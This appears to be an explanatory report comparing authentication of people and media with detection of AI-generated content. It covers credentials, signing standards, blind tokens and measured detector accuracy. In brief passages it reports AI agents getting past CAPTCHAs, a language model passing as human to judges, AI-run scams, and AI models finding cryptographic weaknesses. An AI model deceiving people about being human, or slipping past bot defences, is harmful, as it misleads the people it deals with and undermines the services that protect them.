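# Authenticating people instead of detecting machines on an internet full of AI

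## What does it mean to authenticate people instead of detecting machines?

Internet users often need to know whether an account, caller or picture is genuine. Fraudsters and propagandists used false accounts and doctored photographs long before artificial intelligence, but AI systems that write, speak, draw and browse the web have made such fakes easy to make and hard to recognise. There are two strategies for dealing with them. *Detection* means looking for signs that a machine produced the content or behaviour. *Authentication* means checking positive evidence that a person, device or message is who or what it is claimed to be.

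In the 1980s cryptographers proposed credentials that prove one fact about an anonymous holder, and blockchain developers later coined "proof of personhood" for ways of stopping one participant from voting many times. The use of these tools against AI deception is more recent. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, gave that name to a digital credential that reveals only that its holder is a person. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, argued that engineers should mark trustworthy recordings instead of AI-generated ones. In December 2025 Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram for Meta, made the same argument in a post about the year ahead.

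### One video, two ways of checking it

Suppose a river floods a town overnight, and by morning a video of the high street under water is going round the local chat groups. A resident who doubts the video can upload it to a detection site, which runs a classifier, a model trained on large collections of real and generated clips to tell them apart by statistical traces in the pixels and sound. The classifier returns a score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the site labels everything above some threshold as probably AI-generated. A lower threshold catches more fakes, but it also raises the false positive rate, the share of genuine videos that the site wrongly flags. The result is an estimate, and its quality depends heavily on whether the classifier's training data included output from the same generator.

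Suppose the person who filmed the street used a phone that signs its recordings. When the phone saves the video, it computes a hash, a short code based on the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024), an essay on alternatives to deepfake detection, compares the hash to the numbered plastic seal on a lorry. The shipper sends the number separately, and the receiver checks that it matches. The phone signs the hash with a secret key that stays inside its hardware and attaches the signed hash to the file. When the resident opens the video, her app recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and looks up whether the signer is on a trust list, the published list of signing keys that such apps accept. The main open standard for these records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance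 and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies support.

Kherraz proposes signing pictures as close to the physical world as possible. In a digital camera, the sensor turns light into electrical charge, and a converter turns the charge into bits. A licensed chip directly after the converter, with its own key, would sign the picture before any software processes it. Kherraz calls this watermarking, although the chip only adds a digital signature and hides nothing in the image.

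A detector gives an answer for every file, though sometimes a wrong one, while a signature check gives a firm answer only for files that carry a signature, and many cameras do not sign. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) therefore keep detectors as a last resort for unsigned media, even though they estimate accuracy of about 95 per cent at best, on known generators and with nobody trying to fool the software. The European Broadcasting Union (2025) also wants both approaches used together.

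### Four facts that a proof can establish

"Genuine" can mean several things, and schemes differ in which of them they establish.

- *Presence*: some human being is there, and not only a program.
- *Uniqueness*: this human being counts once, with no second enrolment under another name.
- *Identity*: this is one particular person, such as your sister or the company's finance director.
- *Capture*: a physical device recorded a scene.

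Presence, uniqueness, identity and capture are separate properties, and a service may need some without the others. A dating site that wants to keep out bots needs to check presence and uniqueness, but not legal names. A man with five email accounts in his own name meets an identity requirement with each account but fails a uniqueness requirement. A news desk that receives footage from a war zone needs evidence of capture, meaning that a camera recorded the scene, and may be safer not knowing who filmed it.

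Four kinds of schemes are meant to establish these facts. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a human, usually one who has not already enrolled. A verified credential is a digitally signed statement about a person, such as their identity or age, from a body that checked it. In capture-time signing, a device signs a recording as it is made, as the phone did with the flood video. Trusted-channel callback means checking a request by contacting the supposed sender through a channel already known to the recipient. For example, a father who gets a tearful call for money from someone who sounds like his daughter hangs up and calls the number he already has for her.

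| Family | Presence | Uniqueness | Identity | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Verified credential | Indirectly, because the issuer checked a person | Only if the issuer limits credentials and the site can spot repeats | Yes, or a single attribute such as age | No |
| Capture-time signing | No | No | Only if someone adds a name | Yes |
| Trusted-channel callback | Yes, if the known person answers | No | Yes | No |

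C2PA's core standard does not cover the identity of photographers or publishers, though extensions let them add it. The standard accepts signatures from cameras, editing software and publishers. Kherraz objects that a publisher's signature persuades only people who already trust the publisher. Someone who distrusts a government, for example, will not believe a photograph just because a ministry signed it. On this argument, a signature made by the camera's sensor at capture could also authenticate a picture taken by a stranger.

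### How a proof works

After the flood, the town council opens an online consultation on a new river wall and wants one comment from each resident. Ines, who lives by the river, wants to comment without giving the council her name.

The council's site needs someone else to vouch for Ines. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide to the standards of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines three roles. An issuer creates the credential, a holder keeps it and presents it, and a verifier checks it. The guide's example is a university, a graduate and an employer. In the town, the issuer is the regional registry office, the holder is Ines, who has the credential on her phone, and the verifier is the consultation site. The office is not involved when Ines comments.

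A digital signature makes that absence possible. The office has two keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps one secret and publishes the other. Software combines the secret key with the statement "the holder of this credential is a resident" to produce a code called the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the statement, but nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the secret key. Changing even one letter of the statement breaks the match, so a forger can't move the signature to a different statement, as they could with an ink signature.

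A thief could still copy the whole credential. To guard against this, the office can include a public key that belongs to Ines's phone. The site then sends the phone a fresh random message, the phone signs it with its secret key, and the site checks the signature. Alkhraishi and colleagues compare this step to a police officer checking the photograph on a driving licence against the driver's face.

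The landowner who opposes the wall sets up 5,000 accounts and has an AI system write a different, fluent comment for each. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent users. Adler and colleagues cite the 2017 consultation of the US Federal Communications Commission on net neutrality, which drew nearly 18 million comments from bots. A detector of machine-written text would have trouble here because plenty of honest residents use AI to tidy their prose. Email addresses and phone numbers do not help much either, because anyone can get more of them. The registry office can limit the landowner to one comment because it checks each applicant against something in the physical world, such as a passport or a visit in person, and gives each one a single credential.

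If Ines's phone sent the credential itself, the signature on it would work like a serial number, and the council and the registry office could compare records to find out who had criticised the wall. To protect her privacy, the phone can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here it proves that she holds a credential signed by the registry office. In outline, the site sends a random challenge, and the phone computes a reply that it could produce reliably only if it held such a credential. The reply doesn't reveal which credential it holds. In the simplest protocols a cheat could guess the right reply half the time, so the site repeats the test with new challenges, and after twenty rounds the cheat's chance is below one in a million. Practical systems get the same assurance from a single challenge drawn from an enormous range.

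The phone can also compute a site-specific pseudonym, a code that stays the same whenever Ines returns to the consultation but that nobody can match to her code on another site. The council can then refuse a second comment from her without knowing who she is. Adler and colleagues' definition of a personhood credential requires both a limit of one credential per person per issuer and use that nobody can trace.

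### The case for proof over detection

In a post excerpted in Engadget's *Instagram chief*, Mosseri predicts that the major platforms will do good work identifying AI content but will "get worse at it over time" as the imitations improve. He concludes that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", and suggests that camera makers sign images at capture. (By "fingerprint" he means signing, though engineers usually use the word for looking up a file's hash in a database.) The AI researcher Ian Goodfellow raised a similar worry in 2017 when, according to The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust*, he called it "a little bit of a fluke, historically" that people had been able to rely on video at all.

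Kherraz argues that detection should get harder because developers train generative models to reproduce the statistical patterns of real images, sound and text as closely as they can. Each improvement removes some of the traces that detectors rely on. Hidden marks in AI output do not solve this, because people can run models that do not add them, and some country will always be willing to host such models. Young and colleagues think detectors are worth having, but they also describe a permanent "cat-and-mouse" race between generators and detectors.

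A signature does not become less reliable in the same way. A generator that makes more realistic floods is no better at computing the phone's signature, because the signature depends on a key and not on how the water looks. Adler and colleagues base personhood credentials on two limits of AI systems, which cannot pass as people offline or break advanced cryptography. The landowner's AI cannot appear in person at the registry counter, even though it may write better than Ines.

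Kherraz also thinks that signing genuine photographs does less damage when it fails than marking AI-generated pictures does. Stripping the mark from an AI-generated picture lets it pass for real, while stripping the signature from a genuine photograph removes its proof but doesn't make any fake look authentic. Kherraz adds that rules would be easier to enforce on camera and microphone makers, who are few and easy to find compared with the people who can run an AI model. The Blu-ray industry already licenses every player, gives devices their own keys and revokes the keys that hackers expose.

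Adler and colleagues also argue that content detectors can miss deception and flag honest people. A person can use AI to deceive without publishing any AI-generated content, for instance by running hundreds of accounts that only repost real people's opinions on one side of a question. A content detector would have nothing to flag. They imagine a man who lost his fluent speech and now talks on the phone through an AI copy of his own voice. Companies that filter out synthetic voices keep flagging him. Their detectors correctly identify the voice as synthetic, but he still needs a way to show that he is a person.

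Authentication assumes that a proof is reliable if it is hard to forge, and that assumption is its weak point. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that US security agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though without "an immediate and widespread threat". Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but urged businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Authentication is therefore in a race with attackers too, but its race seems slower than detection's, because a standards body can replace an algorithm before an attack becomes practical, whereas a detector's makers often meet a new generator only once its fakes are circulating. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a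 newer family of signatures, and W3C's working group is drafting a way to protect credentials already in people's wallets if the issuer's key is later broken. An attacker can also bypass the cryptography by pointing a signing camera at a screen that shows a generated picture, a problem Kherraz admits and hopes to reduce by also recording depth.

Engadget's article makes a more practical complaint about Mosseri's version, accusing him of "admitting defeat" and handing Meta's problem to the camera makers, with few details about how signing would work at that scale. Mosseri does not treat signing as sufficient, however. In extracts in BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content*, he calls labels "only part of the solution" and asks platforms to show an account's location, start date and other posts.

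### What a valid proof leaves open

None of these schemes is meant to show that a statement is true. C2PA's explainer states that provenance, the record of a file's origin and edits, cannot settle whether the content is accurate, and Young and colleagues add that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The flood video's signature can show that a certain kind of phone recorded it and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not support a caption saying that the council ignored three warnings. Credentials have the same limit. Under W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a verifier who has confirmed that a credential is authentic and current must still apply its own rules to the claims before relying on them. A careless issuer can sign a false statement, and the signature will still be valid.

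They also don't show that a verified person wrote something unaided. Adler and colleagues accept that someone might have an AI agent run a romance scam from a verified dating profile, or might post misleading AI-generated material from a verified account. The credential only limits how many such accounts one person can run. Kherraz concedes that verification can't show who or what composed a text, because text doesn't come from a sensor. If Ines asks a chatbot to write her whole comment on the river wall, the site will accept it, and the council will know that one resident submitted it.

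## How well does detection still work?

Part of the case for authentication is the prediction that detectors will get worse as generators improve. By the end of 2026, that has largely happened for video and for the checks meant to keep programs off websites. But software now recognises machine-written English prose very reliably, far better than it did two years ago. Results for images and speech vary widely from one tool to the next.

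### Text

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews. One detector, Pangram 4.1, is a commercial classifier trained for this task. Most of the others were general-purpose AI models such as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Each model received a single document and had to judge whether a person or a machine had written the words, and which had come up with the ideas, without web access or writing samples to compare. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97.3 per cent of the texts produced entirely by a machine, and Pangram caught 96.7 per cent.

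A detector for schools or publishers must also avoid accusing honest writers. On 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Pangram raised no false alarms and Gemini 4 Carbon raised one, a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol caught slightly more of the AI text, almost 99 per cent, but wrongly flagged 0.10 per cent of the human texts. Rates this low are hard to measure precisely, because a detector with a true rate of 0.03 per cent would have about one chance in twenty of making no mistakes on 9,687 texts.

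One of the co-authors works for Pangram Labs, but an outside test in July 2026 gave similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, ran three commercial detectors on 495 passages that established writers had published before 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction, so novelists have good reason to ask which detector a publisher uses. All three caught at least 99 per cent of ordinary AI text. Evasion lowers detection rates, and the same products missed between 10 and 18 per cent of AI text that was harder to recognise.

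Detectors do worse when a person supplies the ideas and a machine writes or polishes the prose. The three strongest models that Desai and colleagues ran on all the documents recognised the prose as AI-written in 81 to 83 per cent of such cases, and an open classifier called ProseLens did so in only 46 per cent. Part of the shortfall depends on how much editing makes a text the machine's work, which a detector cannot determine. The benchmarks count any text that has passed through an AI model as AI prose, and in the lightest edits the model had changed a median of 2 per cent of the words. Pangram applies the label only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score it on these texts.

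The results may also not hold for a two-line post, since the documents averaged 751 words, and the false positive rates cover only English. Recent news is harder to classify. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 articles published after every model in the test was released. The general-purpose models flagged as AI-written between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the articles that Pangram judged to be human. Nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles, and newer AI models may have written some of them, so the true error rate could be lower.

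Even so, better AI has made AI text easier to detect, at least for software, which contradicts the prediction. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged both the prose and the ideas correctly 27 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, did so 59 per cent of the time, and the best current models reach 91 per cent. Across 61 models, this accuracy rose almost in step with general ability. The same models can sometimes name the person who wrote a text.

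### Video

In *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues built a test from 271 real and 2,420 generated clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. An AI model described the scene in each real clip, and seven recent video generators made matching fakes from the descriptions. Some generators also received the real clip's first frame. The researchers cut every video to five seconds, removed the sound, and discarded videos with captions or logos, which might have revealed whether a clip was real.

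Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then judged a mixture of these clips and clips from two older collections. They recognised 52.6 per cent of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in the older collections. They also called 24.0 per cent of the real DF26 clips fake. They called clips from one generator, LTX 2.3 working from a real first frame, fake 25.2 per cent of the time, about as often as the real ones. Viewers at home usually have sound, more than five seconds of video and some idea of where a clip came from, so they may do better.

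Detection software did little better. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. A score of 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than chance. The nine scored between 75.6 and 94.3 on one of the older collections, but between 44.0 and 69.7 on DF26. One detector scored only 13.6 on clips from the generator Grok Imagine, so it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real footage.

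All nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection in which the fakes are real videos with altered faces. To see how much this mattered, the researchers retrained the best detector on official-statement clips from one free generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on the other kinds of scene. Its score rose from 66.5 to 96.8 on Grok Imagine, from 76.6 to 95.6 on Google's Veo 3.1 and from 88.3 to 93.1 on Wan 2.6, but fell from 71.0 to 69.9 on Kling 3.0. The mean across all the generators rose only from 76.0 to 82.3. Retraining on clips from Wan 2.2 instead barely changed the mean, and retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 lowered it.

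The difference between text and video detection is therefore partly due to the age of the detectors. Desai and colleagues tested products and models from the autumn of 2026, whereas the video detectors were trained on seven-year-old fakes. New training data can restore much of a video detector's lost performance, but nobody seems able to predict which data will work.

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe how their company, BitMind, tries to keep its detector current. It runs a permanent competition that pays some participants for new fakes and others for detectors that catch them, and it builds its product from the results. Over successive versions, the AUROC on video from generators that were new to the earliest version rose from 86.4 to 93.6. On deepfakes that circulated on social media and elsewhere in 2024, the product scored 82 for video, compared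 with 79 for the best rival commercial detector and 63 for the best free one.

BitMind was testing its own product, but Miyachi and Uys also report an unfavourable result. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks clips, but a platform has to pick a threshold and act on it. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of genuine videos, the detector caught 24 per cent of the fakes.

### Images and speech

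The gap between commercial and free tools is also large for images. On the 2024 collection, Miyachi and Uys report an AUROC of about 92 for BitMind, 90 for the best commercial rival and 56 for the best free detector. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues tested 36 tools on 100 deliberately difficult images, such as near-perfect face swaps and real photographs edited with AI on a phone. Commercial services had the best median performance, followed by general-purpose AI models and then free detectors, though a few free detectors did about as well as the best general-purpose models. Some tools ranked the images well but gave less accurate verdicts because their thresholds were badly chosen.

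A high accuracy figure on the same test can mean little, because 79 of the 100 images were fake. A program that answered "fake" every time would be 79 per cent accurate and useless. With only 21 real images, each false alarm raises the false positive rate by almost five points. The collection is good for comparing tools on hard cases, but a newspaper can't use it to estimate how many genuine photographs a tool would reject.

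Speech detectors have trouble with unfamiliar generators, as video detectors do. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested four detection methods on 12,000 clips made with three recent speech generators that work in different ways. Methods that worked on one generator could fail on another. For example, a detector based on speech-recognition software had trouble with a generator built like a chatbot. A detector from the researchers' own company separated real from fake almost perfectly on all three, but this result needs independent confirmation because the company sells the detector.

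Fake voices are even harder to detect on phone calls, because telephone networks compress sound and distort the traces that detectors look for. The listener also needs an answer within seconds. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, sorted 389 papers on deepfake detection methods from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Video of public figures accounted for 71 per cent and audio for another 28.5 per cent. The audio papers almost always dealt with recordings that could be analysed without time pressure, and none was mainly about detecting a fake during a live call. Raza argues that researchers prepared for faked politicians while the harm came from cloned voices in scam calls and from sexual images that people made of classmates and acquaintances.

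### Automated visitors

Websites also try to detect machines by their behaviour. The best-known method is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a person and hard for a program. Porcelli (2026) reviews recent tests in *Clear Human Web* and concludes that CAPTCHAs no longer work as a barrier. One program passes every challenge in reCAPTCHAv2, a widely used version, in no more attempts than a person needs. Researchers who tried seven commercial solving services and six AI agents (AI systems that act online over many steps with little supervision) found that CAPTCHA-based defences were broadly ineffective. The puzzles have also become harder for people.

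New CAPTCHA designs can still keep machines out for a while. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026) describes interactive puzzles that people solved on the first attempt 98.8 per cent of the time and that none of the tested agents could solve reliably. The agents worked from screenshots and a list of the items on the page. They often looked at the right part of the puzzle and then did the wrong thing, such as clicking "Submit" when they should have dragged a piece. Their long, failed attempts also cost money, which favours the website. However, Porcelli cites a later study in which a solver that learns from experience recovered from each new defence within months.

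Conversation is also an unreliable test, at least when people are the judges. In one experiment that Porcelli cites, judges talked to a person and to a language model told to act human, and picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time.

Websites receive a large volume of automated traffic, and knowing that a visitor is a program is not enough to decide whether to let it in. The security company Thales estimates that programs generated more than 53 per cent of web traffic in 2025. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, attributed 47 per cent of that year's web page requests on its network to people and 44 per cent to bots other than AI crawlers. Some of those bots come from search engines, and most publishers want them. Porcelli would also admit a program that fetches pages for a reader who vouches for it.

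### When fakes are rare

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common AI-made items are. Suppose a platform receives a million items in a day and AI made 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. A detector that catches 97 per cent of the AI items flags 9,700 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.01 per cent, it also flags 99 of the 990,000 human items, so about 99 per cent of its flags are right.

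If the platform relied on viewers who perform like the DF26 volunteers, they would flag 5,260 of the AI items, but also 237,600 (24 per cent) of the human ones. Only about 2 per cent of their flags would be right, so removing everything they flagged would take down about 45 genuine items for every fake. The table applies the same arithmetic to two other results.

| Who or what is judging | AI items flagged | Human items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
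|---|---|---|---|
| Best text detectors (97% caught, 0.01% false positives) | 9,700 | 99 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on text (98.6% caught, 0.10% false positives) | 9,860 | 990 | 91% |
| BitMind on video (24% caught, 1% false positives) | 2,400 | 9,900 | 20% |
| DF26 viewers on video (52.6% caught, 24.0% false positives) | 5,260 | 237,600 | 2% |

A detector with a false positive rate of 0.10 per cent wrongly accuses ten times as many people as one with a rate of 0.01 per cent. If a video detector flagged only one genuine clip in a hundred, four out of five of its flags would still be wrong.

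The share of flags that are right depends on how much of the platform's content is AI-made. Porcelli cites an estimate that by mid-2025 about 35 per cent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. If 35 per cent of the platform's items came from AI, 54 per cent of the viewers' flags would be right, although the viewers would be no better at judging any single clip. If AI made only 100 of the million items, about half the flags from even the best text detector would be wrong. The calculation assumes that error rates measured in a test also hold on the platform, which is doubtful for short posts, other languages and new generators.

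### What a perfect detector would miss

Even a detector that never made a mistake would not catch every deception, because some involve no AI-generated content. Examples are a genuine video of a flood in another town, posted with a false caption, and a scam letter that the swindler wrote himself.

In other cases the victim already knows that a machine made the content. Raza counts sexual images made without the subject's consent as the largest observed harm from deepfakes by number of victims. Correctly labeling such an image as fake does not give a student back her privacy after her classmates have passed it around. People often share these images in encrypted chats, where the platform cannot scan them on its servers.

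Anyone who needs human behaviour can also buy it. By 2010, according to Porcelli, people were selling CAPTCHA solutions for as little as a dollar per thousand. A human had solved each puzzle, as the test required, but the program that bought the answer still got in.

A perfect detector would also miss the fake accounts in Adler and colleagues' example, which only repost real people's words. Many misleading accounts involve no AI. In its annual report for 2023, Meta estimated that about 4 per cent of its monthly active users were false accounts and about 10 per cent were duplicates, meaning extra accounts held by someone who already had one. A perfect detector would miss the duplicates because a real person uses each of them.

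## How can you prove you are a person without saying who you are?

A platform could get rid of duplicate accounts by asking every user for a passport, but it would then know who everyone is. Personhood credentials would let it count people without learning their names. Adler and colleagues set two requirements for these credentials.

- *Credential limits*: an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential.
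- *Unlinkable pseudonymity*: the holder appears on each service under a separate pseudonym. Nobody can trace it to her or match it to her pseudonym elsewhere, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

An issuer has to recognise anyone who comes back for a second credential, but nobody should be able to recognise that person when they use the first. Cryptographers meet both requirements by letting the issuer see the person at enrolment and then breaking the link between enrolment and use, with either blind-signed tokens or site-specific pseudonyms.

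The limit applies to each issuer separately, so one person may have three pseudonyms on a forum that accepts credentials from a tax office, a bank and a university. Adler and colleagues accept this because they want people to have a choice of issuers and think a single central issuer would be riskier.

### Why somebody has to enrol people

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that a network cannot realistically count its users without a central authority. Computers on a network receive only messages, and one machine can send them under any number of names. The network can test whether two names belong to two machines by making both do something at the same time that one machine could not do alone, such as a heavy calculation. But a participant with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest member can then pass for a hundred members. If the tests happen at different times,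 one machine can pass any number of them.

Later researchers tried to use friendships between users instead. Porcelli cites one such system, SybilGuard. Its designers conceded that an authority checking government-issued numbers would control the problem easily, but objected that no single body has the trust of users worldwide and that requests for sensitive information scare people away. Both designs below keep the authority and try to limit what it learns.

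### Tokens that the issuer cannot recognise

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the blind signature for digital payments in 1982. It is a signature on a message that the signer cannot see. In an example with small numbers, the issuer publishes 33 and 7 and keeps 3 secret. To sign a number, the issuer cubes it and divides by 33, and the remainder is the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the seventh power and dividing by 33. The remainder should be the original number.

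Alice's browser picks 20 as its token. If it sent 20 to the issuer, the issuer would return the signature 14 and could recognise the pair later. So the browser chooses a random blinding number, 2, and raises it to the seventh power, which gives 29 because each result in this scheme is the remainder after dividing by 33. It multiplies 20 by 29 and sends the result, 19. The issuer cubes 19 and returns 28. The browser divides 28 by the blinding number and gets 14, a valid signature on 20, because the issuer's cubing turned the 29 back into 2.

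The issuer has seen 19 and 28, and a website will see 20 and 14. The issuer cannot connect the two pairs, because a different token with a different blinding number could also have produced 19. Real keys replace 33, which is 3 × 11, with a number hundreds of digits long. The scheme is safe from forgery only while nobody can work out that number's two prime factors.

Privacy Pass, an internet standard, carries such tokens to websites. Its designers wanted to spare users of Tor, a network that hides people's addresses, from constant CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare and Apple use it, but their tokens show only that someone solved a puzzle or has a genuine device. Porcelli proposes an issuer that would check for a person, using the identity record that EU states must offer in digital wallets. Alice would enrol and then visit a site as follows:

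1. Her browser asks the issuer for tokens. The issuer asks her wallet to prove that it holds a valid identity record, without her name or any other detail, and to supply a pseudonym for use with this issuer.
2. The issuer checks the state's signature on the record and whether the state has revoked it. It writes down only the pseudonym and how often that pseudonym has collected tokens.
3. The browser makes a fixed number of random tokens, say 30, and blinds them. The issuer signs them all, and the browser removes the blinding and stores them.
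4. Alice opens site A. The site asks for a token and names the issuers it accepts.
5. The browser sends one token. The site checks the signature against the issuer's public key, makes sure nobody has spent that token there before, and lets her in until the session ends.

At the end of each period, perhaps a month, the issuer changes its key. Old tokens stop working and Alice collects new ones.

Suppose site A is a newspaper, B is a forum for people with depression, and C is a job board. The issuer knows that the holder of Alice's identity record collected tokens and when, but not where she spent them. Each site knows that some issuer vouches for its visitor. If the sites pool their records, they have three unrelated random numbers and cannot tell that the same person sent them, unless her network address reveals it. Each site counts her once, but nobody can work out from the three counts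 how many different people visited.

If the issuer helps the forum, they still can't match a token to Alice mathematically, but they might identify her by timing. If she collects tokens at 9.14 and a new visitor arrives at the forum ten seconds later, they could guess that the visitor is Alice. Her browser should therefore collect tokens well before she needs them, so that she could be any of the people who collected some under that key. A dishonest issuer could also sign Alice's tokens with a key that it used for nobody else. Porcelli's browser would refuse any key that did not appear on the public list of issuers.

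If Alice abuses other forum members, the moderators can end her session, but they cannot recognise her when she returns with a new token. The issuer could refuse her more tokens, but it never sees what she did. Porcelli's tokens therefore give more privacy than Adler and colleagues' definition requires, but they lack the lasting pseudonym it includes.

### How many visitors can one person be?

Porcelli derives a limit on the identities that a person can have on one site in one period. Each session costs a token that the site has not seen before, and the site takes tokens only from issuers it accepts. Each issuer signs a fixed quota per person, and the tokens expire with the key. So the number of visitors that person *p* can be on site *s* during period *e* is at most the sum of those quotas:

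*N(p, s, e) ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ*

*k₁* is the quota of the first issuer the site accepts, *k₂* that of the next, and so on. If the council's consultation site accepts one issuer with a quota of 30 and another with a quota of 20, one person can appear as at most 50 visitors a month. The landowner who wanted 5,000 false commenters would need the tokens of 100 people. The same sum applies to personhood credentials, but every quota is one, so a person can appear as three visitors on a site that accepts three issuers.

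Quotas cannot be that small in a token system, because Alice uses the same supply of tokens for every site. If she opens ten sites a day for thirty days, she needs 300 tokens, and she could spend all 300 on the consultation. With that quota and one issuer, the landowner needs only 17 people. A browser can also reach the limit on several sites by spending the same tokens on each, though the sites could then link those visits. A site can limit the damage by capping how many pages a visitor may fetch in a session.

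The limit holds only if the issuers are honest. An issuer that signs without checking, or signs more than its quota, lets machines into every site that accepts its signatures until someone removes its key from the list.

It also holds only if each person has one pseudonym with each issuer, and current European wallets do not ensure that. They must let a user hold several pseudonyms with one service and delete them, so someone who has used up a quota can present the same identity record under a new pseudonym and get another quota. The landowner could collect 17 quotas of 300 by himself. The issuer could count identity records instead of pseudonyms, but it would have to recognise a record each time, which would fail once wallets held batches of single-use copies. One person may also have several wallets. The EU wallet architecture calls for a pseudonym with an enforced limit, which Porcelli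 regards as the solution, but the current technical concept does not support one.

### One code per site

In the other design, which uses no tokens, Alice's phone holds a credential and a secret number. When she visits site A, the phone feeds the secret and the site's name into a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The output is her pseudonym on A. She sends it with a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a valid, unrevoked credential from an accepted issuer and that she computed the pseudonym from the secret tied to that credential. Because the output depends only on the secret and the site's name, she has the same pseudonym each time she returns to A and a different one on B.

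The secret must come from her phone, not from the issuer. If the phone used her identity number instead, the issuer could run the function on every number in its register, with the forum's name, and look for Alice's code in the forum's records. The code should also depend on the site's name. PACT, an anonymous credential for browsers that Mozilla announced in June 2026, computes its code from the credential and the period but not the site. Porcelli points out that such a code would either identify Alice across A, B and C or restrict her to one of them in each period.

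| Who is looking | Blind-signed tokens | Site-specific pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Alice enrolled, and when she collected tokens | Alice enrolled |
| Site A | Somebody the issuer vouches for | The same, plus a code it will recognise next time |
| Sites A, B and C together | Three unrelated tokens | Three unrelated codes |
| Site A and the issuer together | No match, unless timing gives her away | No match |

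In Porcelli's version, the state's identity record serves as the credential, so users don't have to trust a separate issuer, and each person gets one code per site in each period. The forum's moderators could ban Alice's code for the rest of that period without knowing who she is. This version would also need Tor to hide her network address.

Not all the parts are ready. Longfellow, a scheme by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, can prove on a phone in less than a second that someone holds a wallet credential, without the state changing how it issues the credential. But the published version reveals at least one attribute, the European specifications leave out pseudonyms, and the EU's reference wallet app does not enable the proofs. World, a private company that enrols people by scanning their irises, already uses zero-knowledge proofs with a separate code for each context.

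### Can AI break the cryptography?

In 2024, Adler and colleagues assumed that AI could not break advanced cryptography. At the time, nobody knew an efficient way to solve the mathematical problems it relies on. Several events in 2026 tested that assumption.

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering as a standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model took two public keys set as challenges and recovered keys that could sign messages, in a few hours on one server. Another team attacked HAWK using a different mathematical approach with help from GPT-5.6. No deployed system used HAWK, and neither do the credentials described here. But experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the weakness, so the attack is good evidence that AI can make real discoveries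 in this field.

The security of blind RSA tokens depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers. On 3 September Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). The previous record, an 829-bit number, had stood since February 2020.

Factoring records are still far below the key sizes in use. *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security, meaning that breaking it takes about 2⁷⁴ steps. The Privacy Pass standard specifies 2,048-bit keys for its blind RSA tokens. The same formula gives those keys about 110 bits, so breaking one would take tens of billions of times as much work, and a forger would have to finish before the issuer replaced the key. A better factoring algorithm would reduce that work.

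The December announcements concerned cryptography in daily use. The NSA and two other US agencies announced the AI companies' discoveries, and three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Neither company named an algorithm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, distinguishes these secret findings from the papers Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the newest standards.

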